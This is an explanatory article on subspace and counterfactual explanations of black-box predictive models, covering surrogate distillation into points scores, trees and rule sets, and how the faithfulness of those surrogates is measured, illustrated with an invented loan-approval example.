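# Counterfactual and subspace explanations of black-box predictive models for human decision makers

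## Black-box models, the people who use them, and the two kinds of explanation

Subspace and counterfactual explanations are two ways to describe how a predictive model behaves when it is too complex for its users to read. A subspace explanation divides the cases into regions, such as borrowers under 40 and those 40 or over, and gives a few simple rules for each region. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a single case that would have changed the prediction. Computer scientists have proposed both mainly for models that inform decisions about people, in medicine, lending and the criminal courts.

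### Features, scores and thresholds

A predictive model is a computer program that takes known facts about a case, called features, and estimates something unknown. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) gives the example of a bank's loan model, which uses features such as the applicant's income, age and home address to estimate the risk of lending to them. Developers choose the model's general form, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs closely fit the records of earlier borrowers.

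Many of these models first produce a score, a single number that summarizes the features for a yes-or-no decision. The score is often the estimated probability of some event, here that the borrower defaults. A threshold then turns the score into a decision, and *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness* gives 0.5 as a common threshold.

The right threshold depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Suppose a default costs a lender four times what a repaid loan earns. At a default probability of 0.2, the expected loss (0.2 × 4) equals the expected gain (0.8 × 1), so this lender should refuse anyone whose score is above 0.2. Applicants with scores of 0.21 and 0.90 then get the same refusal, which doesn't show them that a small change in circumstances might have been enough to get the first approved but probably not the second.

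In an invented example, a lender has run 1,000 past applicants through its model. The output was "refuse" for 300 and "approve" for 700. One of the refused applicants is 32 years old, with an income of $50,000, savings of $4,000 and debt of $20,000. The loan officer can see these features and the refusal, and can also enter any other applicant, real or made up, and see the output.

### Why a model that anyone can query is still a black box

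The lender's model could well be a boosted-tree model. A decision tree is a chart of questions about the features that ends in an answer, and a small one is easy to follow. Boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. In *Anchors*, for example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained 400 boosted trees on data from the lending website Lending Club. A person could read any one of these trees, but the prediction comes from the sum of all their outputs.

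A neural network, the other common choice, passes the features through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear step after each layer. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, and even that network had 941 weights.

Printing out all 941 numbers would not help a loan officer much. Zednik points out that the numbers interact nonlinearly, so someone who knows all of them can still hardly predict how a given input becomes a given output. Many networks also capture abstract properties of the data that do not correspond to any single weight. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik treats a system as opaque to a particular person when that person does not know the elements that would explain its behavior. The same model can therefore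 be a black box to the loan officer but less opaque to the engineer who maintains it.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) counts a model as a black box if it is too complex for people to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. Its formula is proprietary, and it needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, more than half of the completed surveys will contain at least one error, and a judge who sees only the score has little chance of noticing.

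Being able to query the model freely is of limited help to a loan officer. Four features with 100 possible values each make 100 million possible applicants. The officer can look up any one of them but not all of them, and would still have to find the pattern in a long list of answers. A second program can query the model instead and report a short result. Such programs can produce both subspace and counterfactual explanations, so an owner can keep the formula secret and still have the model explained, as long as the owner allows the queries.

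### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An alternative is to use a model that people can read. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls this explanation by design and distinguishes it from black-box explanation, where someone adds an explanation to a finished model. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on readable models. She finds that simple models often perform about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful features, and that a three-rule model using only age and the number of past crimes predicts re-arrest as accurately as COMPAS.

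Where such a model exists, the case for a black box plus an explanation looks weak. But judges and loan officers often have no say in which model they use, because someone else has already bought or built it. In practice, they need to know what an explanation added afterwards can offer.

A global explanation covers the whole model, while a local explanation covers only its output for one case. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) states the global task formally: given a black box *b* and a dataset *D*, find a predictor that people can understand and that mimics the behavior of *b*. Such a simple imitation is called a surrogate, and it might be a small decision tree or a set of rules.

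The two can differ. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) warn in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature with great influence across the whole model may hardly matter near a particular case, and vice versa. Debt might account for most of the lender's 300 refusals, while savings determined the outcome for the 32-year-old.

Three local methods come up constantly in this literature, and all of them can work from queries alone.

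LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016) generates altered copies of one case, runs each through the black box, and fits a weighted sum of a few features to the outputs, with copies closer to the original case counting for more. For the refused applicant, LIME would list a few features with their weights, some pointing toward refusal and others against it.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which takes the difference between a model's output for one case and its average output, and divides it among the features. The shares add up exactly to that difference. Each feature's share is the change in the model's expected output when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over every order in which the feature values could be revealed.

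Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) define an anchor as an if-then rule that applies to the case being explained and nearly determines the prediction. At least 95 percent of altered cases that still satisfy the rule must get the same output. In their Lending Club model, a FICO score (a standard US credit rating) of 649 or below was enough to anchor the prediction "bad loan".

Shapley values, the game-theory formula behind SHAP, are still among the most popular approaches, according to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). But a list of weights leaves out things a loan officer would want to know. One is which other cases the explanation applies to. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, where "not" counts toward a positive label in a sentence containing "not bad". A reader who assumes the same is true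 of "not good" will predict the model's output wrongly, and the list of weights includes nothing to prevent that mistake. The list also leaves out how large a change would alter the decision. A SHAP value for debt gives debt's share of the difference between the applicant's score and the average, but that number alone is not enough to work out how much less debt would have led to approval.

### The two kinds of explanation

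A subspace explanation states each rule together with the region where it applies. For the lender, it might read: "Among applicants under 40, the model refuses those with debt of 15 or more and savings under 10; among applicants of 40 or over, it refuses those with income under 30." This is a global explanation because the regions together are meant to cover all or nearly all cases. An anchor also states where it applies, but it starts from one case and is not meant to describe the rest.

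A counterfactual explanation shows how much the inputs in a single case would have to change for the model to make a different decision. For the 32-year-old, it might read, "If debt had been 14 instead of 20, and everything else the same, the model would have approved the loan."

A user can check the counterfactual with a single query, by entering the applicant with debt of 14 and seeing whether the model outputs "approve". Checking the subspace rules requires counting how often they match the model's output across many applicants. They will almost always have exceptions, because a handful of rules is approximating hundreds of trees or weights. However, the counterfactual covers only one altered applicant and gives no information about any other, including an applicant with debt of 13.

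### Who wants to know what

An explanation of a model that helps one person may not help another. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system, including the people who build it and the people whose data went into it. The most important roles here are the decision maker, the affected person and the auditor.

Decision makers need to know when to follow the model, and their needs change over time. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview when first adopting a risk model and later wants the reasons behind one patient's score. Decision makers also need to know what the model leaves out. Rudin notes that COMPAS scores don't account for the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider it separately. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the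 score already includes it.

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, observe that physicians may also want to know how accepting or rejecting a model's output would affect their risk of being sued, and whether they can use the explanation to argue a patient's case against an insurer. LIME and SHAP were not designed to address these legal concerns.

The affected person starts from the decision and usually did not choose to deal with the model. Wachter and colleagues propose that an explanation could help this person understand why the decision was made, find grounds for contesting it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. The importance of each aim depends on the setting. In the scenarios of Tomsett and colleagues, a loan applicant mostly wants to know how to lower their risk score, while a defendant refused bail may want to challenge the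 decision as discriminatory.

These interests can conflict with the decision maker's. A lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it. Mansi and colleagues argue that companies have much stronger reasons to build useful explanations for the physicians and landlords who use their systems than for patients and tenants.

Auditors, who include regulators and sometimes a defendant's lawyers on appeal, care about compliance and safety. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) places them outside the organization that runs the system, along with the people whose data it holds. An auditor may want to run repeated what-if cases, for example varying only an applicant's age to see whether the output changes. Tomsett and colleagues point out that investigating a past decision requires the system to respond as it did at the time, so a lender that keeps updating its model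 would also have to keep the old versions.

One person can have more than one role. At a bank, the clerk who enters the data may only pass on a decision whose logic senior staff have set. In medicine, Tomsett and colleagues count both the doctor and the patient as decision makers, though they call this debatable, because the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient makes the final choice.

Subspace explanations were at first meant roughly for decision makers and auditors, who deal with many cases, and counterfactuals for affected people, who have only their own. Loan officers and doctors now see counterfactuals too. An applicant wants to know what would have led to approval, but a loan officer has to judge whether the refusal was right, and knowing that a debt of 14 would have reversed it doesn't settle that question.

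### From tree extraction to subspaces

Explaining a program's output was easier when people wrote the rules themselves. MYCIN, a 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections, could explain a diagnosis by listing the hand-written rules that had led to it. Trained neural networks contained no such rules, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to extract rules from them. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented TREPAN, which grows a decision tree that imitates a network. Earlier extraction methods often required a particular kind of network or training method. TREPAN needed only the network's answers to queries, so Craven and Shavlik noted that it could also work on other opaque models.

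Work on single predictions took longer to become prominent. In 2013, David Martens and Foster Provost introduced a forerunner of counterfactual explanation, a method that looked for words whose removal from a web page would stop a classifier from labeling the page "adult". Wachter and colleagues call it the closest earlier work in machine learning, but add that removing words is hard to apply to features like income, which can take any value in a range. LIME followed in 2016 and SHAP in 2017. Also in 2017, amid a dispute over whether European data protection law gives people a right to an explanation, Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals as a general form of explanation for automated decisions.

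Anchors appeared in 2018, as did Rudin's objection to explaining black-box models at all. In January 2019, *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, by Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, took up the older, global approach in a new form. It presented MUSE, a framework that produces separate rules for separate subspaces and lets a doctor or judge choose the features that define those subspaces.

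## Distilling a complex model into a score, a tree or a set of rules

TREPAN and MUSE both use distillation, which trains a surrogate model on a black box's outputs. The surrogate is usually a points score, a decision tree or a set of if-then rules, and much the same procedure produces all three.

### The basic procedure

The lender first chooses inputs, most obviously its 1,000 past applicants. A program can also make up applicants, which helps where there are few records. The program enters each applicant into the black box and records the output. It then fits a simple model, kept below a size limit, to predict those outputs. This fit does not use data on whether past borrowers repaid.

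Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, call this way of fitting "oracle coaching", with the black box as the oracle. It rarely requires a new learning algorithm, because the lender can train an existing one on the black box's outputs instead of the real outcomes.

The new column is easier to fit in one respect. Of two borrowers with identical features, one may have repaid and the other defaulted, and no model can predict both outcomes correctly. The black box, however, gives both borrowers the same output. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026), which distills a model that uses recordings and transcripts into one that needs only the recordings, lists this as an advantage of the method. But a good surrogate also copies the black box's mistakes, such as refusing people who would have repaid.

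The size limit can be a maximum number of weights, splits or rules, or a minimum number of cases per rule. Mairhöfer and colleagues generally required each end point (leaf) of a tree to hold at least 10 percent of the training cases, which allows at most ten leaves. Without a size limit, a perfect copy is sometimes possible. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2020 result by Vidal and Schiffer that any boosted-tree model or random forest (a large set of trees that vote or average) can be converted into a single exactly equivalent tree, and that an algorithm can find the smallest such tree. But even the smallest exact tree may be far too big to read, so a readable tree usually disagrees with the black box in some cases.

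### Labels or probabilities

Many black boxes output a probability as well as a label, and either can be the surrogate's target. The two applicants with default scores of 0.21 and 0.90 are both above the lender's threshold of 0.2, so they get the same label. A surrogate fitted to the labels only has to learn where the line between refusal and approval runs, while one fitted to the probabilities also has to learn how far each applicant is from that line. If the lender then raised its threshold to 0.3, it could keep the probability surrogate and change the cutoff, but it would have to refit the label surrogate.

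People often first convert the probability *p* to log-odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because log-odds have no upper or lower limit and so suit a model that adds up points. The threshold of 0.2 becomes −1.39, and the two applicants get −1.32 and 2.20. The usual measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the black box's output that the surrogate reproduces.

A surrogate that matches a model's numerical predictions more closely doesn't necessarily match its decisions more closely, because errors far from the decision threshold lower R² without changing any label. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in HFpEF* reports small trees that imitate models of how much individual heart-failure patients would benefit from a drug, one tree for each of four trials. The tree with the highest R² (0.665) agreed with its model 78.8 percent of the time, while the tree with the lowest (0.540) agreed 80.6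 percent of the time. A surrogate trained to reproduce the model's labels is probably better for a loan officer who mainly wants to know who gets refused.

Probabilities can also contain little more information than the labels. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, distilled models that take labeled examples as part of their input. When such a model scored its own training cases, it gave values close to 0 or 1 because their labels were in its input. To avoid this, they split the data and scored each part with a model that was given only the other parts. Their goal was speed, and their surrogates were boosted trees that people can't read, but a readable surrogate would have the same problem.

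### The points score

A points score gives each feature a whole number of points and adds them up. Doctors use one called CHADS2 to estimate stroke risk in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over add one point each, and an earlier stroke adds two. In the version printed in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016), a total of 0 means a risk of 1.9 percent and a total of 6 means 18.2 percent.

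A panel of experts chose those points. A program can instead choose them from data, by looking for the weights *w* and constant *w₀* that minimize

Σ log(1 + exp(−*yᵢ*(*w*·*xᵢ* + *w₀*)))

where *xᵢ* holds the features of case *i*, and *yᵢ* is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. Each term is close to zero when the total has the right sign and is large, and grows when the sign is wrong. The weights must be small whole numbers, and only a few may differ from zero. Ustun and Rudin fitted their scores to real outcomes. For a surrogate, *yᵢ* is the black box's output. They prefer this formula to simply counting wrong labels, which would tune the score to a single pass mark and leave the totals unreliable as estimates of risk.

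Requiring whole-number weights makes the problem hard. Fitting ordinary weights and then rounding them can distort the model. In an example from *FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), weights of 1.45, 0.87, 0.83, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.15 round to 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which removes half of the features and makes the first three count equally. FasterRisk instead scales the weights up by each of many multipliers, then rounds them one at a time while tracking the loss.

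Suppose that a fit to the lender's 1,000 recorded outputs gives this formula, with amounts in thousands of dollars:

log-odds of approval = 0.082 × income + 0.197 × savings − 0.103 × debt − 4

Rounding straight away would turn all three weights into zero. Multiplying by 50 first gives 4.1, 9.85 and −5.15, which round to 4, 10 and −5, and the constant becomes a pass mark of 200. Age gets no points. The refused 32-year-old scores as follows:

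| Feature | Points per $1,000 | Applicant | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4 | $50,000 | 200 |
| Savings | 10 | $4,000 | 40 |
| Debt | −5 | $20,000 | −100 |
| Total | | | 140 |

The total is 60 points below the pass mark, so the surrogate refuses the applicant, as the black box did. Dividing −60 by the multiplier of 50 gives log-odds of −1.2, or an estimated 23 percent chance that the black box approves such an applicant. Lenders' scorecards use a similar scale. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) describes how scorecard developers fix the number of points that doubles the odds of repayment. In this example, about 35 points double the odds of approval.

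With such a score, a loan officer can work out on paper that $1,000 of savings offsets $2,000 of debt. The missing 60 points could come from $6,000 more in savings, $12,000 less debt, $15,000 more income, or a mix of these. Ustun and Rudin say that decision makers like risk scores partly because the scores let them gauge several changes at once.

However, all of these calculations describe the surrogate. With a debt of 14, the applicant would score 170 on the surrogate and still fail, but the black box approves the applicant at that debt, as the earlier counterfactual showed. The officer should therefore check any change found on paper by entering it into the black box before telling the applicant about it.

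The score also applies the same rates to everyone, so it can't show that debt matters only for applicants with little savings. Yes-no conditions help with curved effects. In one of Liu and colleagues' scores for breast lesions, being 45 or over adds one point and being 60 or over adds three more. The scores that Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) build from such conditions in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* needed 60 percent fewer rules on classification tasks than those from AutoScore, a regression-based tool. That comparison also used real outcomes as the target. But when the effect of one feature depends on another, a score needs a separate line for the combination, and a tree is often more natural.

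### The extracted tree

Each question in a tree splits the data again. If 1,000 applicants split evenly each time, about 62 are left in each branch after four questions and about 8 after seven. With only eight applicants, the algorithm's choice of the next question depends partly on chance. This is hard to fix when the tree is learned from real outcomes, but when it imitates a black box, we can generate more applicants and query the black box about them.

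At each point in the tree, TREPAN generates random applicants who meet the conditions that lead there, such as savings under 10 and debt of 15 or more. It gets the network's label for each applicant and chooses the next question using at least 1,000 cases.

TREPAN extends the tree at the leaf where it expects the largest gain in fidelity, which it estimates by multiplying the share of cases that reach the leaf by the share of those cases that the tree gets wrong. A leaf with 30 percent of the applicants and 10 percent errors scores 0.03, so TREPAN splits it after a leaf with 10 percent of the applicants and 40 percent errors, which scores 0.04. TREPAN stops splitting a leaf once nearly all cases there get the same label, and Craven and Shavlik also capped the tree at 15 questions. A question can take the form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which combines several conditions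 in one step but takes longer to check by hand.

On four datasets, the extracted trees matched their networks on 85.7 to 95.9 percent of test cases. They also predicted the real outcomes better than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, grew directly from those outcomes. For heart disease, the extracted trees were 81.8 percent accurate, compared with 71.0 percent for C4.5's trees and 84.5 percent for the network. On a task of finding protein-coding regions in DNA, TREPAN needed 10 questions on average, compared with 155 for C4.5.

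One weakness of TREPAN is that it draws each feature of its made-up cases separately, so it can produce an applicant with a tiny income and enormous savings. The black box will label this applicant too, and the tree may use questions on people who hardly exist. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) first describes the training data as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. For the lender, one cluster might hold young applicants with low savings and another older applicants with more. To draw a case for a given point in the tree, the program works out how much of each cluster meets the conditions leading there, picks a cluster in that proportion, and draws a case from the part that meets them. The older "born-again" method draws cases from everywhere and discards those that don't meet the conditions, which leaves few cases deep in the tree.

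Bastani and colleagues also checked whether repeated runs give the same tree. They extracted ten trees from one random forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared the questions at matching positions. With 2,000 generated cases per split, 52 percent of the questions were identical with their method and 22 percent with the born-again method. With 20,000 cases, the figures were 67 and 25 percent. Even then, their method gave different questions in about a third of the positions, although the forest never changed, so a doctor should not draw strong conclusions from any single question.

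*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) describes a later algorithm, TREPAC, which has a statistical guarantee. TREPAC uses learning theory to estimate how many queries and questions the tree needs, and the user sets a limit on the number of questions.

A decision maker can follow any case through a tree along one path to one leaf, so it is always clear which conditions apply. Each leaf also describes a group of cases, but that group can be very small. *Risk factors and a predictive model for steinstrasse formation* distills a boosted-tree model that predicts whether stone fragments will block a child's ureter after shock wave treatment. The tree has 13 leaves and a fidelity of 84.4 percent. One of its high-risk rules has four conditions and is based on six patients, three of whom had the complication. The thresholds are in standardized units (one condition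 is a "Triple-D Score" above −0.85), so a urologist would have to convert them before using the rule.

### Decision lists and decision sets

Rules can also be written without a tree. A decision list puts them in a fixed order, and the first rule that fits a case decides it. For the lender's applicants under 40, a list might be: "If savings are 10 or more, approve. Otherwise, if debt is 15 or more, refuse. Otherwise, approve." This list is short and never ambiguous, but an officer who looks only at the middle rule may expect an applicant with a debt of 18 and savings of 12 to be refused, when the first rule approves them. To use a rule far down a list, the reader has to keep in mind that none of the earlier rules fit the case.

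In a decision set, the order of the rules does not matter, and each rule contains all of its own conditions, as in "If savings are under 10 and debt is 15 or more, refuse." The officer can therefore apply a rule on its own. However, rules may conflict or leave some cases uncovered. If the set also contains "If income is 60 or more, approve", a high earner with little savings and a lot of debt satisfies both rules. A decision set therefore needs a way to break ties and a default label for cases that no rule covers.

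To build a set of rules, a program typically collects combinations of conditions that occur often in the data, then searches for a small selection that works well together. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. Bastani and colleagues found that one decision-set program could not handle their diabetes data, which had 384 features.

### BETA

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, the predecessor of MUSE. The paper presents BETA as the first method that optimizes a global explanation for fidelity, lack of ambiguity and size together and lets users explore it by choosing features.

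A BETA rule has an outer condition that defines a subspace, an inner condition, and a label. "Age under 40" could be the outer condition, "debt of 15 or more and savings under 10" the inner one, and "refuse" the label. From the candidate rules, the program looks for the set that maximizes

λ₁(*P* − conditions) + λ₂(*O* − shared features) + λ₃(*O′* − overlaps) + λ₄(covered cases) + λ₅(*F* − disagreements)

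"Conditions" is the total number of conditions in the set. "Shared features" counts the features that appear in both an outer and an inner condition, which makes the two levels harder to tell apart. "Overlaps" counts how often two rules apply to the same case, and "disagreements" counts how often a rule's label differs from the black box's. *P*, *O*, *O′* and *F* are constants that keep the terms from becoming negative. The user sets the λ weights or tunes them on data, and also sets hard limits on the number of rules, the length of a condition and the number of subspaces. When two rules conflict, the one that agrees more often with the black box is used. Cases that no rule covers get the label that the black box gives most often to such cases.

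Finding the best set is too slow in general, so BETA starts with one rule and keeps deleting or exchanging rules as long as each change improves the total enough. The result provably reaches about a fifth of the best possible total. This guarantee is weak because the total includes four enormous constants. An explanation with no rules receives all four, so its total is already close to the maximum unless λ₄ is very large.

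Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues used BETA to distill a five-layer neural network that classified about 33,000 people as depressed or healthy. BETA reached about 85 percent agreement with the network using an average of 10 conditions per rule, which is still a lot to keep in mind, while the other rule-based methods needed at least 20. Its rules covered 95 to 98 percent of cases, with an overlap of 1 to 2 percent.

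In a study, 33 participants answered questions about what the rules implied for particular patients. They were right 94.5 percent of the time with BETA, taking 160 seconds on average, compared with 89.2 percent and 231 seconds with an ordinary decision set, and 83.7 percent and 369 seconds with a decision list. The questions tested whether people could read the rules, but not whether they could predict the network in the cases where the rules were wrong.

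### Distillations from 2026

The best form of surrogate varies with the dataset. Mairhöfer and colleagues used 12 methods to distill random forests of 500 trees on 67 public datasets. On 23 of the 28 datasets with a numerical outcome, SLIM produced the closest copy. It grows a small tree and fits a separate linear formula in each leaf, so each leaf works somewhat like a points score. On the 39 datasets with categorical outcomes, inTrees, which produces an ordered rule list, had the best average rank. It takes its rules from inside the forest, so it would not work on a true black box. Next came two kinds of plain tree that needed only the forest's predictions. Mairhöfer and colleagues warn that a surrogate can match a forest's outputs while relying on different features.

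A language model can also write the surrogate. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients. The models used 25 facts about each patient to predict one of two outcomes within six months: death alone, or either death or dependency. The 32 models included boosted trees, neural networks and copies with planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could examine the models only by querying them. For each model, it typically made about a dozen tool calls in 16 minutes, then wrote a formula for the model's log-odds using linear terms, terms that start at a threshold, and products of two features.

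On later patients, these formulas had an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a surrogate that an analyst fitted by ordinary regression. Neural networks were the hardest to copy, at 0.941 and 0.925. Giving the language model the weights of two of the networks helped little, raising R² on those two from 0.947 to 0.951. The language model's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms against 42 for the analyst's. A program can evaluate 128 terms instantly, but a doctor could not add them up at the bedside. Liu and Yang expect that a shorter formula would be less faithful.

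## What faithfulness means and how it is measured

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the black box. The usual measure of this is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate gives the same output as the black box:

fidelity = (cases where *E*(*x*) = *B*(*x*)) / (all cases tested)

Here *B*(*x*) is the black box's output for case *x*, and *E*(*x*) is the surrogate's. Craven and Shavlik used this measure for TREPAN in 1995. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues note in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that it is still the popular choice for global explanations, despite several criticisms.

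### Fidelity for the lender's score

Suppose the lender compares its points score with the black box on its 1,000 past applicants and gets these counts:

| | Black box refuses | Black box approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score refuses | 230 | 50 | 280 |
| Score approves | 70 | 650 | 720 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The two disagree on 50 + 70 = 120 of the 1,000 applicants, so fidelity is 88 percent. It might be slightly lower for new applicants, since the lender fitted the score to these 1,000.

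The figure is also less impressive than it sounds. A "surrogate" that approved everyone would already agree with the black box on 70 percent of applicants. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes reporting the improvement over a simple reference like this one:

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate) / (disagreement of the reference)

A skill of 1 means exact agreement with the black box, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative value means the surrogate is worse than the reference. The lender's score has a skill of 1 − 120/300 = 0.6.

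Fidelity can also differ between the two outputs. The score matches 650 of the black box's 700 approvals (93 percent) but only 230 of its 300 refusals (77 percent). The second figure matters more to a loan officer who wants to understand refusals. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes this kind of separate calculation for data where one output is much more common than the other.

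The lender cannot tell from any of these figures who would repay. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. The small part of a network's behavior that a surrogate misses may be the part that made the network better than a simple model.

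### What the average hides

Suppose that 80 of the lender's applicants are 60 or over and account for 40 of the 120 disagreements. Fidelity is then 50 percent for the older applicants, no better than a coin toss, and 91.3 percent for the other 920. The average of 88 percent is close to 91.3 percent because the older group is small.

The consequences depend on the direction of the errors. If the black box refuses and the score approves in all 40 cases, the refusals could look like this:

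| Applicants | Black box refuses | Score refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 80 aged 60 or over | 60 (75%) | 20 (25%) |
| 920 under 60 | 240 (26%) | 260 (28%) |

The black box refuses older applicants almost three times as often as younger ones, but an auditor who read only the score would think the lender treats the two groups about equally. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves that, in general, a surrogate misstates the difference between two groups' refusal rates by exactly the difference between its average errors for the two groups, where wrong refusals and wrong approvals count with opposite signs.

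They propose two measures of such gaps. One is the overall fidelity minus the fidelity of the worst-served group, which is 88 − 50 = 38 points for the lender. The other is the average difference in fidelity over all pairs of groups. The lender has only one pair, so this is 91.3 − 50 = 41.3 points. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) later used the same two measures.

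Balagopalan and colleagues calculated these measures for four datasets. The table gives the first measure, in percentage points, for explanations of neural networks. The additive model is a surrogate that adds up a separate curve for each feature.

| What the network predicts | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race (five groups) | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
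| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race (two groups) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Most of these gaps are small, and the very large ones all come from one dataset. But LIME's overall fidelity was always above 85 percent, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the 21-point gap. When the black box was a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability), no gap exceeded 4 points. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest, so a lender can't tell from group size which group to check.

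SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its shares then add up exactly to the model's output, but gaps appeared when it used fewer.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, looked for gaps between groups with a different measure. They added a little random noise to all the features except the five that an explanation ranked highest, then recorded how much the model's prediction changed. A large change means the explanation missed something important. They found a significant difference between groups in 11 of the 36 combinations of six explanation methods, three datasets and two kinds of model. Chance alone would produce about two. Seven of the 11 involved neural networks.

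Closing the gaps has proved difficult. Balagopalan and colleagues trained tree surrogates on data with equal numbers from each group, but this didn't help on most datasets and made one gap much wider. Retraining LIME with extra weight on the cases it first got wrong narrowed the gaps for neural networks on three of the four datasets. They also retrained the bar-exam network to treat racial groups more equally. The tree surrogate's average gap between groups then fell from 7.4 points to 0.8 when they compared yes-no outputs, but rose from 5.8 to 7.0 when they compared how well the surrogate ranked the students.

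To estimate the harm, they simulated an admissions officer who sees the bar-exam predictions with explanations. Larger fidelity gaps between men and women led to larger gaps in the accuracy of the officer's decisions. With 60,000 applicants a year, more than 200 would get a wrong decision because of the explanations alone. But the simulation's figures for human behavior came from studies of a different task, so this number is only a rough illustration.

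### Agreement on probabilities, and where to test it

The black-box model refused both applicants, giving one a default probability of 0.21 and the other 0.90. A surrogate that gave both 0.60 would also refuse them, so its fidelity for this pair would be perfect. A stricter measure is the average squared difference between the two models' probabilities, which here is (0.39² + 0.30²)/2 = 0.12.

Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1. Burger shows that if outcomes followed the black box's probabilities, the average squared difference between the surrogate's probabilities and the black box's would exactly equal the surrogate's extra error on this score, compared with the black box.

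Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the test cases. Burger trained a neural network on artificial data with two features and picked 50 points where the network was almost undecided. For each point, Burger fitted a simple local surrogate to 3,000 randomly altered copies and tested it on 4,500 others. The average squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.054 over all the test copies but 0.109 over those closest to the point. Only 4.3 percent of the copies were that close, so they hardly affected the average. A borderline loan applicant needs an explanation that is accurate for cases close to their own, and an average over a wide neighborhood can hide errors there.

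Altered copies may also describe people who could not exist, and high agreement on such applicants is of little use to a loan officer. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in US census records, and 73 percent of the generated people were impossible, mostly because their capital gains or losses were negative. Most people have zero for both, so random noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative three-quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features also made 73 percent of the people impossible, while drawing real records from nearby produced no impossible people.

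### Precision and coverage of a rule

The natural measure of faithfulness for a single rule is precision, the share of cases meeting the rule's conditions that the black box labels as the rule does. The 95 percent requirement for anchors is a minimum precision. Reports of precision also have to include coverage, the share of cases to which at least one rule applies.

Suppose the rule "If savings are under 10 and debt is 15 or more, refuse" applies to 200 of the lender's 1,000 applicants, and the black box refuses 190 of them. The rule's precision is 95 percent and its coverage is 20 percent. If the explanation is this rule plus a default of "approve", it differs from the black box on 10 applicants covered by the rule and on the 110 other applicants whom the black box refuses. Its fidelity is therefore 88 percent, the same as the points score's. But the rule nearly always matches the black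 box where it applies and does not explain the other 110 refusals, while the score's errors could fall on any applicants. A loan officer would use the two explanations differently, so fidelity alone is not enough to choose between them.

### Does the explanation give the model's own reasons?

All of these measures compare outputs, but people who ask for an explanation often want to know which facts the model used. In US lending, the official interpretation of the rules on credit denials requires a lender's stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that this requirement still stands, although the US consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025.

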